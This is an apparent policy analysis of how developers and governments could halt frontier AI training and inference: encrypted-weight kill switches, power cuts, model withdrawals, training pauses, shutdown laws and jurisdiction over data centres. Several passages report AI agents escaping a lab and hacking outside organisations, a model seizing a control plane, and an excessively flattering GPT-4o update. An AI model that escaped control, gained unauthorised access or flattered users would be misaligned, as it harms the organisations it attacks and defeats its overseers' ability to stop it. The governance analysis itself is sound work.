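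A developer can get more control over a partner's copies of a model if every stored copy is encrypted and the developer runs the key management system. It can then refuse to release the key. The partner's servers would keep running with the weights already in memory, but they couldn't load the model again after a restart. To stop them sooner, the developer could require the serving software to check for authorization every hour and shut down if it receives none. The air-gapped installation couldn't use this arrangement.

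None of this works on weights that people have downloaded without such protection. Kryś and colleagues argue that releasing weights doesn't give everyone a model's full capabilities, because running it at scale takes specialised chips that most people can't afford. A government could therefore order the big data centres to stop serving the model. That would end most large-scale use, but people could still run copies on their own machines.

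#### When to cut the power

Physical controls still matter if an operator refuses to act, or if an intruder or the model has taken over the control plane. Disconnecting the site from the network stops customers' requests and prevents the weights from being copied out over it, but the model can continue running inside. Cutting the power stops the model, but disconnecting the grid may not be enough because data centres have batteries and generators. A full power cut also stops everything else in the building, including other customers' work at a cloud site.

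A power cut at one site disrupts training more than inference. If the trainer is on the campus, cutting the campus's power halts the run. If one of the 30 inference sites loses power, the traffic-routing software will probably send that site's customers to the other 29, and the customers may notice only slower service.

#### What cloud outages reveal about central control

An order to reject requests for one model could spread through a cloud provider's central software as quickly as a faulty policy did at Google Cloud on 12 June 2025. Someone had entered the policy, which contained blank fields, into the system that checks incoming requests. According to Google's incident report, it spread worldwide within seconds and crashed the checking software in every region. Engineers finished rolling out a fix in about 40 minutes, but the largest region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover.

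A control-plane failure doesn't necessarily stop the machines. On 20 October 2025, a fault in AWS's northern Virginia region disrupted the launch of new virtual servers for about 14 hours, while servers already running mostly kept going. Some global functions, such as changes to account permissions, also depended on that region. A developer that lost its control plane in this way might be unable to stop its running models by normal means. It would need a separate way to stop the machines at each site, such as local staff with authority to disconnect them.

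### How quickly companies have withdrawn models

The clearest case of a sudden withdrawal came in June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June it received a government order to suspend access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order in a letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

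Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. GitHub (2026), which offers Claude models in its coding assistant Copilot, suspended Fable 5 on the same date. The order had arrived with less than seven hours of that day left, Eastern time. Other Claude models stayed available.

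Restoring access to the models took longer than withdrawing it. Some American organisations got Mythos 5 back after the government approved this on 26 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to its own services on 1 July, after 19 days. It said it would restore access on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry as quickly as possible. A technique that Amazon researchers had used to get past Fable 5's safeguards had led to the order, and Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier to block that technique. Anthropic didn't report any change to the model itself, so it had probably kept the weights in storage throughout.

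Anthropic obeyed the order but disputed the reasons for it. It said the technique revealed nothing that weaker models couldn't find, and that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. It wanted the government to have the power to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. The case is strong evidence that a developer can withdraw a model quickly. It also shows that a withdrawal can be ordered on weak grounds.

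Replacing a faulty version can take longer than switching a model off, because the service has to keep working. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o and found that the new version flattered users excessively. It began restoring the previous version on 28 April, which took about 24 hours to do without disrupting the service. OpenAI could do this only because it had kept the old weights.

Planned withdrawals are slower still and sometimes incomplete. On 31 July 2026, GitHub gave Copilot users a month's notice that it would withdraw six models, but kept one of them for individual subscribers on annual plans (GitHub, 2026). GitHub's *GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex deprecated* (2026) describes a withdrawal that left GPT-5.2 running in the code-review feature. An inspector who checked only the chat window could have wrongly concluded that GPT-5.2 was no longer in service.

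A partner's ability to keep a model running depends on whose machines it uses. GitHub's *Claude Fable 5 experiencing degraded performance* (2026) reports that a fault at an outside model provider caused errors with Fable 5 in Copilot for four and a half hours on 16 July. The service recovered only after the provider dealt with the fault. If the provider had switched the model off, GitHub's customers would have lost access to it. The hypothetical developer's partner has the weights on its own machines, so it could keep running the model without the developer.

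### OpenAI's pause in training

OpenAI halted part of its training in the summer of 2026 while keeping its services running. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the decision to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cyberattack capability. For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. On 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, though smaller runs continued. Forlini reports that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety, and that work on customer products continued.

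The company decided what to stop by job rather than by building. Immediately after the incident, it paused frontier models in its research clusters if they could run code or use tools that could reach the internet. Much of that work was inference, which can cause harm without changing the weights. Engineers then reviewed the jobs one by one, and in mid-August many were still waiting to move to more secure systems.

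OpenAI also set a timetable for future halts. It aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting worrying activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. An hour is long enough for three or four steps of reinforcement learning. It is also long enough to send a 2-terabyte model over a 10-gigabit line twice, so the limits on outgoing data have to hold until someone acts.

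A developer has much less to undo if it stops before release. In September, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. OpenAI therefore did not have to ask anyone to take the model out of service.

### California's "full shutdown" and the laws that followed

California's legislature passed a bill in August 2024, SB 1047, that would have required developers to be able to shut down their models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month. The bill mainly covered models that took more than $10^{26}$ calculations and over $100 million to train. Before starting to train one, a developer would have had to be able to promptly carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training, the model itself, and any modified versions under the developer's control. The developer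 would also have had to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

The definition included training and inference but didn't require anyone to delete the weights. It would have covered the hypothetical developer's campus and its own 18 sites, but the partner's 11 sites only if the developer "controlled" the copies there. SB 1047 would separately have required companies that rent out large computing clusters to be able to shut down the machines a customer was using to train or run models. That requirement fits a partner that rents machines to a developer better than one that serves the model itself.

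Open-weight developers objected to earlier drafts because they couldn't switch off copies that other people had downloaded. Lawmakers responded by limiting the shutdown duty to models under the developer's control, which made it workable but left out the copies that are hardest to stop. Newsom objected more broadly. He argued that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and could give the public a false sense of security.

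California's later law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026 and doesn't require a shutdown capability. Large developers must publish a safety framework and give the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The European Commission can restrict a model's access to the EU market. The June order against Anthropic shows that the US government could also use export controls to force a withdrawal without a shutdown law.

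### Proposals to slow training while services continue

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance ..." for pacing automated AI development (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). The letter asked for the means to slow development if it became necessary, but didn't call for an immediate pause (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

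*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as controlling when AI above a given level of capability is developed in a country or worldwide. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, describes it in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) as giving companies "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards instead of imposing a fixed delay. Under both definitions, companies could keep serving models they have already released.

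#### Amodei's plan

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, sets out five principles for a law on frontier AI: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators inside companies, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and pacing. *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter article, gives more detail. Companies would have to assess risks when they start training a model or using it internally, as well as at release. Government or licensed testers could block internal training. A company would also have to wait, reportedly for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

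Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of 14 days as an experiment, during which its staff can use a new frontier model for safety and security work but not for research meant to make future models more capable. The company also delayed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the weights and improve alignment, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

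The effect of a wait depends on how often new models arrive. If a company trained a new frontier model every 120 days, a 14-day wait would keep each one out of capability research for about 12% of its time as the company's best model, and a 90-day wait would keep it out for 75%. Staff could still use the previous model, so research would slow down rather than stop.

#### The lawsuit

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the groups want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the groups rely on California's Unfair Competition Law and call five practices unlawful, including recursive self-improvement,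 in which AI builds better AI. A day after the filing, no court had ruled and no defendant had responded.

A ban on new models could leave existing ones in service, though the complaint also challenges the deployment of some advanced systems. The judge would have to decide whether an update to an existing model counts as a new model. Too broad a definition would block safety fixes, but companies could continue post-training under an old name if the definition were too narrow.

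### Would separate sites make a pause easier?

Separating the sites would help outsiders verify a pause more than it would help the developer carry one out. If the hypothetical developer used its campus only for training, an inspector could confirm a pause by watching the campus's power use fall, and the 30 inference sites could continue to serve customers. OpenAI made a similar division between individual jobs, but outsiders had to take its word for what it had stopped.

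At an assumed cost of $2 per chip-hour, leaving 100,000 training chips idle for two weeks would cost $67 million, so the developer would probably serve customers from the campus instead. The campus would still draw a lot of power during the pause, so inspectors would again have to distinguish training from inference.

Rollouts, which are a model's scored attempts at tasks, create another gap. The partner's 11 sites could keep producing them with the trainer off, and the developer could save the best ones for later training. Even out-of-date rollouts would give the next run a head start, so anyone imposing a pause on training would have to specify whether it covers them.

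The developer's internal agents could also improve the code for the next run during the pause, unless the rules cover internal use. Anthropic's 14-day wait addresses this problem more directly than a halt in training does, but what it allows depends on the purpose of the work, so a security team may use a model that a capability team may not use on the same chips. Parekh reports that Anthropic uses restricted clusters for its most sensitive models. Such clusters could help if only permitted teams had access. Moving the chips to a remote campus wouldn't help, since researchers can log in from anywhere.

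#### Objections to a pause

The most common objection is that a company that pauses alone will fall behind. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this as a prisoner's dilemma in which each company might prefer that everyone slow down but loses if it slows down alone. Anthropic once promised to pause training if a model's capabilities outran the company's ability to control them, but withdrew that promise in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's two-week pause and Anthropic's six-week delay show that a company will sometimes accept a short delay anyway, but they provide little evidence about whether it would accept a year-long one.

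A pause in the United States could also help China. Amodei calls a general pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. By his estimate, American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China, so a complete three-month halt could cut that lead by a quarter to a half. Lifland and colleagues reply that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese companies, because the Chinese companies would have weaker models to imitate and less to steal. This effect would probably reduce the loss, but it wouldn't slow the progress that Chinese companies make on their own.

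Amodei also argues that a pause would delay benefits in medicine and science. Keeping existing models in service would preserve their current benefits, but any that depend on a better model would still be delayed.

A strict halt to training could make released models less safe. Anthropic had to train a new classifier before Fable 5 could return, and OpenAI used small training runs to test its safeguards while its largest run was on hold. A pause would need an exemption for such work, and someone would have to decide what qualifies. Training that makes a model better at following its developer's instructions can also make it more useful for building the next one.

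## Which governments can reach which sites

A government can order a company to stop a training run or withdraw a model only if it has legal authority over the company or its machines. It usually has that authority because the machines are on its territory, the company is its national, or the developer offers the model in its market.

*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) uses the territorial and nationality principles from international law. The territorial principle lets a state regulate conduct that happens inside its borders or has substantial effects there. The nationality principle lets it regulate its own people and companies even when they act abroad. Market rules, which set conditions for selling a model to people inside the state's borders, rest mostly on effects there, wherever the chips are.

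| Legal basis | Training it reaches | Inference it reaches | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine is on the state's territory | Runs on that territory | Sites on that territory | The same company's sites elsewhere |
| The company is the state's national | Any run by that company or on machines it operates | Any site where that company serves a model or operates the machines | Foreign companies, and host governments that object |
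| The developer offers the model in the state's market | Any run, but only as a condition of selling the finished model | Service to customers in that market, from any country | Models the developer never offers there |

Suppose the hypothetical developer has its training campus at home and one of its 18 inference sites in a small country abroad. The small country's police can enter that site and its courts can close it, but the developer will probably send the customers' requests to another site. The developer's home government can order it to halt training and switch off all 18 sites, including the one abroad. A third country with many paying customers but no site can demand safety tests before the developer sells there. That third country has little power over a model that the developer uses only internally.

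Several governments can claim authority over the same building, but a claim doesn't guarantee control. Richardson and colleagues note that control also depends on enforcement power, whether the company cooperates, and existing agreements between the governments.

### A census of cloud regions

Most countries can't use the territorial basis because they have almost no AI hardware to regulate. *Compute North vs. Compute South*, by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, lists every cloud region offered in October 2023 by three large American providers (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) and three large Chinese ones (Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent). There were 187 regions in 39 countries. Customers could rent GPUs in 101 of those regions, in 30 countries. China had 27 of the 101 and the United States had 22, together nearly half.

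The researchers then sorted countries by the best Nvidia chip that customers could rent there.

| Group | Countries in 2023 | Best chip available | What the state could regulate, according to the census |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute North | 17, including the United States and China | A100 (2020) or H100 (2023) | Training, and which models run locally |
| Compute South | 13 | V100 (2017) | Mainly which models run locally |
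| Compute Desert | All others | None | Neither |

Only nine regions offered the H100, eight in the United States and one in the Netherlands. The researchers interviewed ten experts, three of them from the cloud companies, to find out why the best chips were so concentrated. Export controls explained why China had no H100s, but not why other countries lacked them. One interviewee said that few customers do groundbreaking AI development, so cloud companies saw "no point spreading the capacity everywhere". They put their best chips in the United States, where most of the early developers were, and developers elsewhere could send their training there with little loss of performance. The interviewees thought inference had spread more evenly because services such as voice assistants need to be near users.

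Lehdonvirta and colleagues argue that a Compute North country could require an audit of a developer's data and algorithms before training began there, and so influence models sold worldwide. That is plausible for the United States, which had 18 of the 48 regions with A100s. Sweden had one, and if it had demanded an audit, a developer could have trained in any of the other 47.

A government can't keep a model out of its country just by banning it from local data centers. Peru, for example, had one cloud region with GPUs. If it had banned a model there, Peruvians could still have used the model from a server in Brazil or Virginia, and for most uses they wouldn't have noticed the delay. To keep the model out, Peru would have needed a rule on which models companies could offer to people in Peru.

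#### What the census leaves out

The census doesn't count chips, so a region with 50 A100s has the same weight as one with 50,000. Cloud companies treat chip counts as highly confidential, and none of the interviewees would share any. The interviewees generally thought that American regions had more chips of each type, in which case the real gap is wider than it appears in the census. The census also leaves out private clusters such as Meta's, government supercomputers and Google's own AI chips, which the researchers thought were probably a significant share of the world's total.

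The groups are also out of date. A V100 has at most 32 gigabytes of memory, so holding a 2-terabyte model would take at least 63 of them, compared with 25 H100s. A region that suited inference in 2023 may now be nearly useless for serving the largest models. The United Arab Emirates was in the Compute Desert, with three cloud regions and no GPUs, only 19 months before it unveiled plans for its 5 GW campus.

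Lehdonvirta and other researchers at Oxford repeated the count in 2025 and added three European cloud companies. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that they found 225 cloud regions, 132 of them with AI chips, in 33 countries. Of these countries, 24 had hardware suitable for training and nine only for inference. The United States had 26 of the 132 regions with AI chips, China 22 and the European Union 27.

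The two counts are hard to compare. Argentina, Chile and Peru had GPUs in 2023, but in the update Brazil is the only South American country with AI chips. China's total also fell by five. The researchers may have stopped counting the oldest chips, or the cloud companies may have retired them.

According to the Oxford paper's abstract, the update covers the home countries of the data centres' owners and chip suppliers, as well as the territory where the data centres are located. ITPro reported that only the United States, China and a handful of European countries had AI data centres on their own soil run by a domestic cloud company.

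### Who operates the data centres

Richardson and colleagues measured how often a data centre's location and its operator point to different governments. In 2024 they used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to ask whether each of 193 countries had any "sovereign compute projects", such as data centres, supercomputers or partnerships with large companies. They checked the sources by hand and recorded 26 facts about each project. The dataset has 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries outside the United States, with a reported value of $360 billion. They counted a company as the operator if it ran the data centre or provided the cloud service there, but not if it only supplied money or hardware.

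| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment value |
|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% |
| Chinese, including inside China | 8% | 5% |
| Domestic, outside China | 10% | 11% |
| From another foreign country | 12% | Almost none |
| Unknown | 53% | 36% |

American companies operate relatively few of these projects, but the ones they operate tend to be expensive. Their share of the value was even higher among projects with a reported AI use, at 56%. Location alone therefore doesn't determine who controls a site. A country can pay for a data centre on its own soil in the name of sovereignty and still have it run by a company that answers to the US government.

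The missing data could greatly change the size of this effect. The American share of value would stay at 48% if none of the projects with unknown operators were American, and rise to 84% if all of them were. Among projects with a known operator, it was 75%. Investment is also an imperfect measure of computing power, since land and labour cost more in some countries than in others. The search question mentioned partnerships with large companies, so it may have favoured projects with foreign partners. The researchers acknowledge that the Chinese figure is almost certainly too low, because China publishes so little about its data centres.

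To estimate how much of the world's computing the American government could reach, Richardson and colleagues added the 54% that Synergy Research Group, a market research company, places in the United States to the American-operated share of the rest:

$$0.54 + 0.46 \times 0.48 \approx 0.76.$$

The sum combines Synergy's estimate of capacity with a 48% share of dollars that includes planned projects, so it is best read as "probably well over half".

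#### What a hold over the operator is worth

A government's power over an operator abroad depends on what its own laws let it demand. The American CLOUD Act of 2018 lets law enforcement agencies obtain data that American companies control, wherever they store it. China's National Intelligence Law requires Chinese companies to help with state intelligence work, including abroad. *Which 'AI Sovereignty' Are You Buying?* (Huynh, 2026) points out that Malaysia hosts both Amazon's and Alibaba's data centres, which exposes sites there to both laws. The benefit for Malaysia is that neither superpower can cut off all its computing.

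Neither law gives a government general power to oversee AI. A warrant under the CLOUD Act could produce a customer's stored prompts, but it wouldn't stop a training run or let anyone count the chips. When the US government wanted two Claude models withdrawn in June 2026, it used export controls. Richardson and colleagues suggest governments could ask operators to keep records of large customers and to check what AI companies say about their computing use. They expect the United States would have to negotiate this with the host countries.

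The European Union is trying to limit this kind of reach by foreign governments. Its proposed Cloud and AI Development Act has four levels of sovereignty, and Huynh explains that it would restrict foreign cloud companies from handling the most sensitive work. For less sensitive work, it would mainly require the data to stay in Europe. An American company could meet that requirement and still be subject to the CLOUD Act.

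### Chinese developers that train abroad

Chinese developers have got around American limits on chip exports by training models at sites outside China. In June 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model on rented servers with Nvidia chips. That November, the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest models in data centres in Southeast Asia.

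When a Chinese developer uses a site in Malaysia, Malaysia has authority over the building and China has authority over the developer. If the operator is a Malaysian company, the United States has authority over neither and can exert control only through the chips. That control is still broad. Richardson and colleagues found American-designed GPUs in every AI project for which they had information about the chips.

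American export rules had mainly controlled where companies sent chips, and a Chinese developer that rented chips in Malaysia imported none. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to bring such rentals under export controls. The commerce department's rule of 19 November 2026 instead requires the chips' supplier to get a licence. The rule's threshold is an amount of computing power, about 760 H100s, so officials don't have to determine whether the customer is using the chips for training or inference.

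A company could still rent just under that amount. At the speed used earlier for audits, 760 H100s would take about five months to do $10^{25}$ calculations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and about four years to do $10^{26}$. The rule should therefore make it hard to train the largest models at a single rented site, but not to train smaller ones. A company might also rent below the threshold from several unconnected operators, and nobody would see the total unless the operators or the government compared customer lists.

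A licence for supplying chips is also much less useful once the chips have arrived. Richardson and colleagues see authority over operators as a complement to export controls because an operator can still turn away a customer years after buying the hardware. But this does little to help the United States with a Malaysian operator that already has all the chips it needs.

### A copyright claim that depended on where training happened

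In the British case Getty Images v Stability AI, the place of training determined how much of the claim could go ahead. Getty, which licenses photographs, sued the London company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, alleging that it had copied millions of Getty's photographs to train the model. Stability admitted using at least some of them but said it had done all the development and training outside the United Kingdom.

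British copyright law covers copying in Britain, so Getty had to show that someone had, for example, downloaded the pictures onto hardware there. A&O Shearman's *Training and deploying AI models around the world* says Getty had difficulty proving this and dropped the training claim on the first day of closing submissions. The defendant was a British company, but that didn't help Getty because the claim depended on where the copying took place, not who did it.

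Getty was left with a claim about the finished model. It argued that Stability had brought an infringing copy into Britain by making the weights available for download there, since making those weights in Britain would have infringed its copyright. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith gave judgment on 4 November 2025 in the High Court of Justice's *Getty Images -v- Stability AI* (2025). *Getty Images v Stability AI* (Adde, 2026) explains that the court accepted that an intangible thing such as a set of weights could count as an "article" under the law, but rejected the claim because these weights were not an infringing copy. Getty took that question to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

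University of London's *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* (2026) concludes that British copyright law will not apply to AI companies that train abroad. That is a fair reading of the law, but the court in *Getty Images v Stability AI* never ruled on it because Getty had withdrawn its claim about training.

Differences in copyright law give developers a reason to train in some countries rather than others. Japan and Singapore allow companies to copy works for commercial data analysis, while Britain allows it only for non-commercial research. The European Union lets copyright owners opt out, and American courts decide case by case whether the copying was fair use. A&O Shearman warns that a developer benefits fully from a country's permissive law only if it does all its copying there. That may be hard for a company that trains across several sites. If it trained in Japan but kept a backup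 of the training data in London, it would have made a copy in Britain.

### How far the EU's market reaches

The EU AI Act requires a developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, even if it trained the model elsewhere. The EU can't directly regulate a training run in Texas, but it can set conditions on how a model was trained if the developer wants to sell it in the EU.

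The Act's safety rules have the same reach. A developer whose model is over the $10^{25}$ threshold for systemic risk must test it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack. A developer that sells such a model to Europeans can therefore have security duties at a campus on another continent.

The threshold also covers work at several kinds of site, because the Act counts computing that improves a model before release, including fine-tuning and making synthetic data. Suppose the hypothetical developer uses $7 \times 10^{24}$ calculations for pre-training on its campus and another $4 \times 10^{24}$ to generate and learn from rollouts, mostly on the partner's machines. The total of $1.1 \times 10^{25}$ is over the threshold, although neither company's machines reached it alone. The EU would depend on the developer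 to add up and report the total.

The main duties in the EU AI Act depend on the developer placing the model on the EU market. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, warns that a company could therefore make its internal models much more capable without anyone outside knowing. According to the legal analysis that Ansari cited, however, the Act covers internal use with only narrow exceptions. The disagreement matters most for a model that a developer uses internally for months before selling it. On either reading, the Act has very little hold over a model that the developer never offers or uses in Europe.

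#### The inquiry into escaped agents

The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model, restrict its sale and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the Commission's AI Office had used its power to demand information from OpenAI and Anthropic.

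The requests concerned the Hugging Face hack and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the report, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the office had asked about security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. By 6 December the Commission was assessing the replies and could open formal investigations that month, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026).

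*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a developer puts a model on the market. On a plain reading, this exemption covers an agent in a laboratory test, whatever the agent did after it got out.

The Commission has at least two possible replies. The exemption covers only work before release, so it wouldn't protect a test of a model already on sale in Europe. It also excludes "testing in real world conditions", which could apply because the agents hacked real companies. But the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and nobody intended these agents to attack anyone. The argument about release dates looks stronger, although it depends on which models were involved and when the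 developer released them.

If the exemption does apply, tests of models that don't yet have their full safeguards could fall outside the Act, regardless of where the tests take place. An agent that escaped from a server in Frankfurt would be exempt under the Act, as would one that escaped from a server in Oregon, though German criminal law might well apply to the hacking.

### State laws on internal use

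California's SB 53 deals with internal use more directly than EU law does. It applies to models that take more than $10^{26}$ calculations to train, and its strictest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Those developers have to send summaries of their risk assessments to the state and explain how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around their oversight. These duties apply even if the model is never released, so they would cover the 20,000 agents on the hypothetical developer's campus.

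New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, counted a developer's own use of a model as deployment unless that use was reasonably necessary to develop or evaluate a model. That wording might have covered an agent that handled the company's invoices but exempted one that wrote code to train the next model, which is the use that worries many safety researchers most. After Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, the state amended it to follow California's law more closely. The amended act takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days.

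These laws apply to the developer wherever it puts its chips, so moving a campus from California to Texas wouldn't avoid SB 53. A summary sent to a state office is only the company's own account, and neither law provides for inspections of the machines.

### When capability comes from inference

The EU and California both use training compute to decide which models need the most attention. This made sense while extra training was the main way to make a model more capable. Ord explains that inference weakens the link between training compute and capability, because a reasoning model can get better results by working on a problem for longer or trying it many times, with no change to its weights or training compute.

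Ord cites research suggesting that ten times as much inference on a task can help as much as 3 to 10 times as much pre-training. If a tenfold increase in inference is worth a factor $g$ in training compute, a model trained with $C$ calculations and run with $k$ times the usual inference performs like a model trained with

$$C_{\text{eff}} = C\,g^{\log_{10} k}.$$

Take a model trained with $10^{24}$ calculations, well under both thresholds, and let it use 10,000 times as much inference as usual.

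| Value of ten times more inference ($g$) | Performs like a model trained with | Above the EU's $10^{25}$? | Above California's $10^{26}$? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $8 \times 10^{25}$ calculations | Yes | No |
| 5.6 | $10^{27}$ calculations | Yes | Yes |
| 10 | $10^{28}$ calculations | Yes | Yes |

Ord uses the middle case as an example. All three cases are probably near the limit of what is possible, because the gains often level off once inference has grown a few hundredfold or a few thousandfold. The gains are also greatest for work such as mathematics and programming, where software can check the answer. Cost is another limit. If an ordinary answer costs one cent, one with 10,000 times the inference costs $100. Few people would pay that to have an email rewritten, but someone who needed 50 very good answers about a weapon would pay only $5,000.

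A company can also spread this inference over many sites, which makes it harder for a government to watch. Ord expects that tracking the largest data centres, checking the identity of cloud customers and controlling chip exports would become less effective, because more companies could supply what a user needs. Countries that host only inference sites might gain some influence over what models can do, but each would have little, since a user it refused could buy the same inference elsewhere.

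#### Inference that goes back into training

Developers can also use inference to improve the next model. One method is to have a model use a lot of inference on a set of problems, train a new model to reach the same answers more quickly, and repeat. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go this way. After 40 days and 29 million games against itself, it had a rating of 5,185 when it searched through possible moves, compared with the low 3,000s for the best human players. Without search it still reached 3,055, so its weights by then held much of what it had once needed search to find.

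Ord thinks it is unclear how far the method would take language models. If it works well, the inference counts towards a training threshold and makes the developer more likely to cross it. But crossing the EU's threshold has little practical effect until the developer sells the model in Europe. A developer could first run many rounds of the method on its own campus, and regulators would then face a far more capable model with very little warning.

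#### Possible repairs

Ord doesn't recommend scrapping the thresholds. Heavily trained models also benefit from extra inference, so the most capable models will probably still exceed them. One option is to add a lower threshold, such as $10^{24}$ calculations, for models trained to use large amounts of inference. This would cover the model in the table, but it would also complicate the rules and include many harmless models.

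Regulators could instead test what a model can do when it has a large inference budget. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models already tells developers to take inference into account. The Commission can also designate a model as a systemic risk because of its capabilities, even if its training used fewer than $10^{25}$ calculations. California's law gives officials no such option. But no one can test a model without knowing it exists, whereas a count of training compute can give notice before the model is finished.

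Ord also mentions rules that apply to a company as a whole. A company's size and spending are hard to hide. Such rules could cover its training runs, its internal agents and the rollouts it rents from other operators, and officials wouldn't have to decide which of these counts as training. The rules would still miss a small company that downloaded an open model and spent heavily on inference for a few dangerous tasks. The cloud company renting it the chips may be the only one able to notice.
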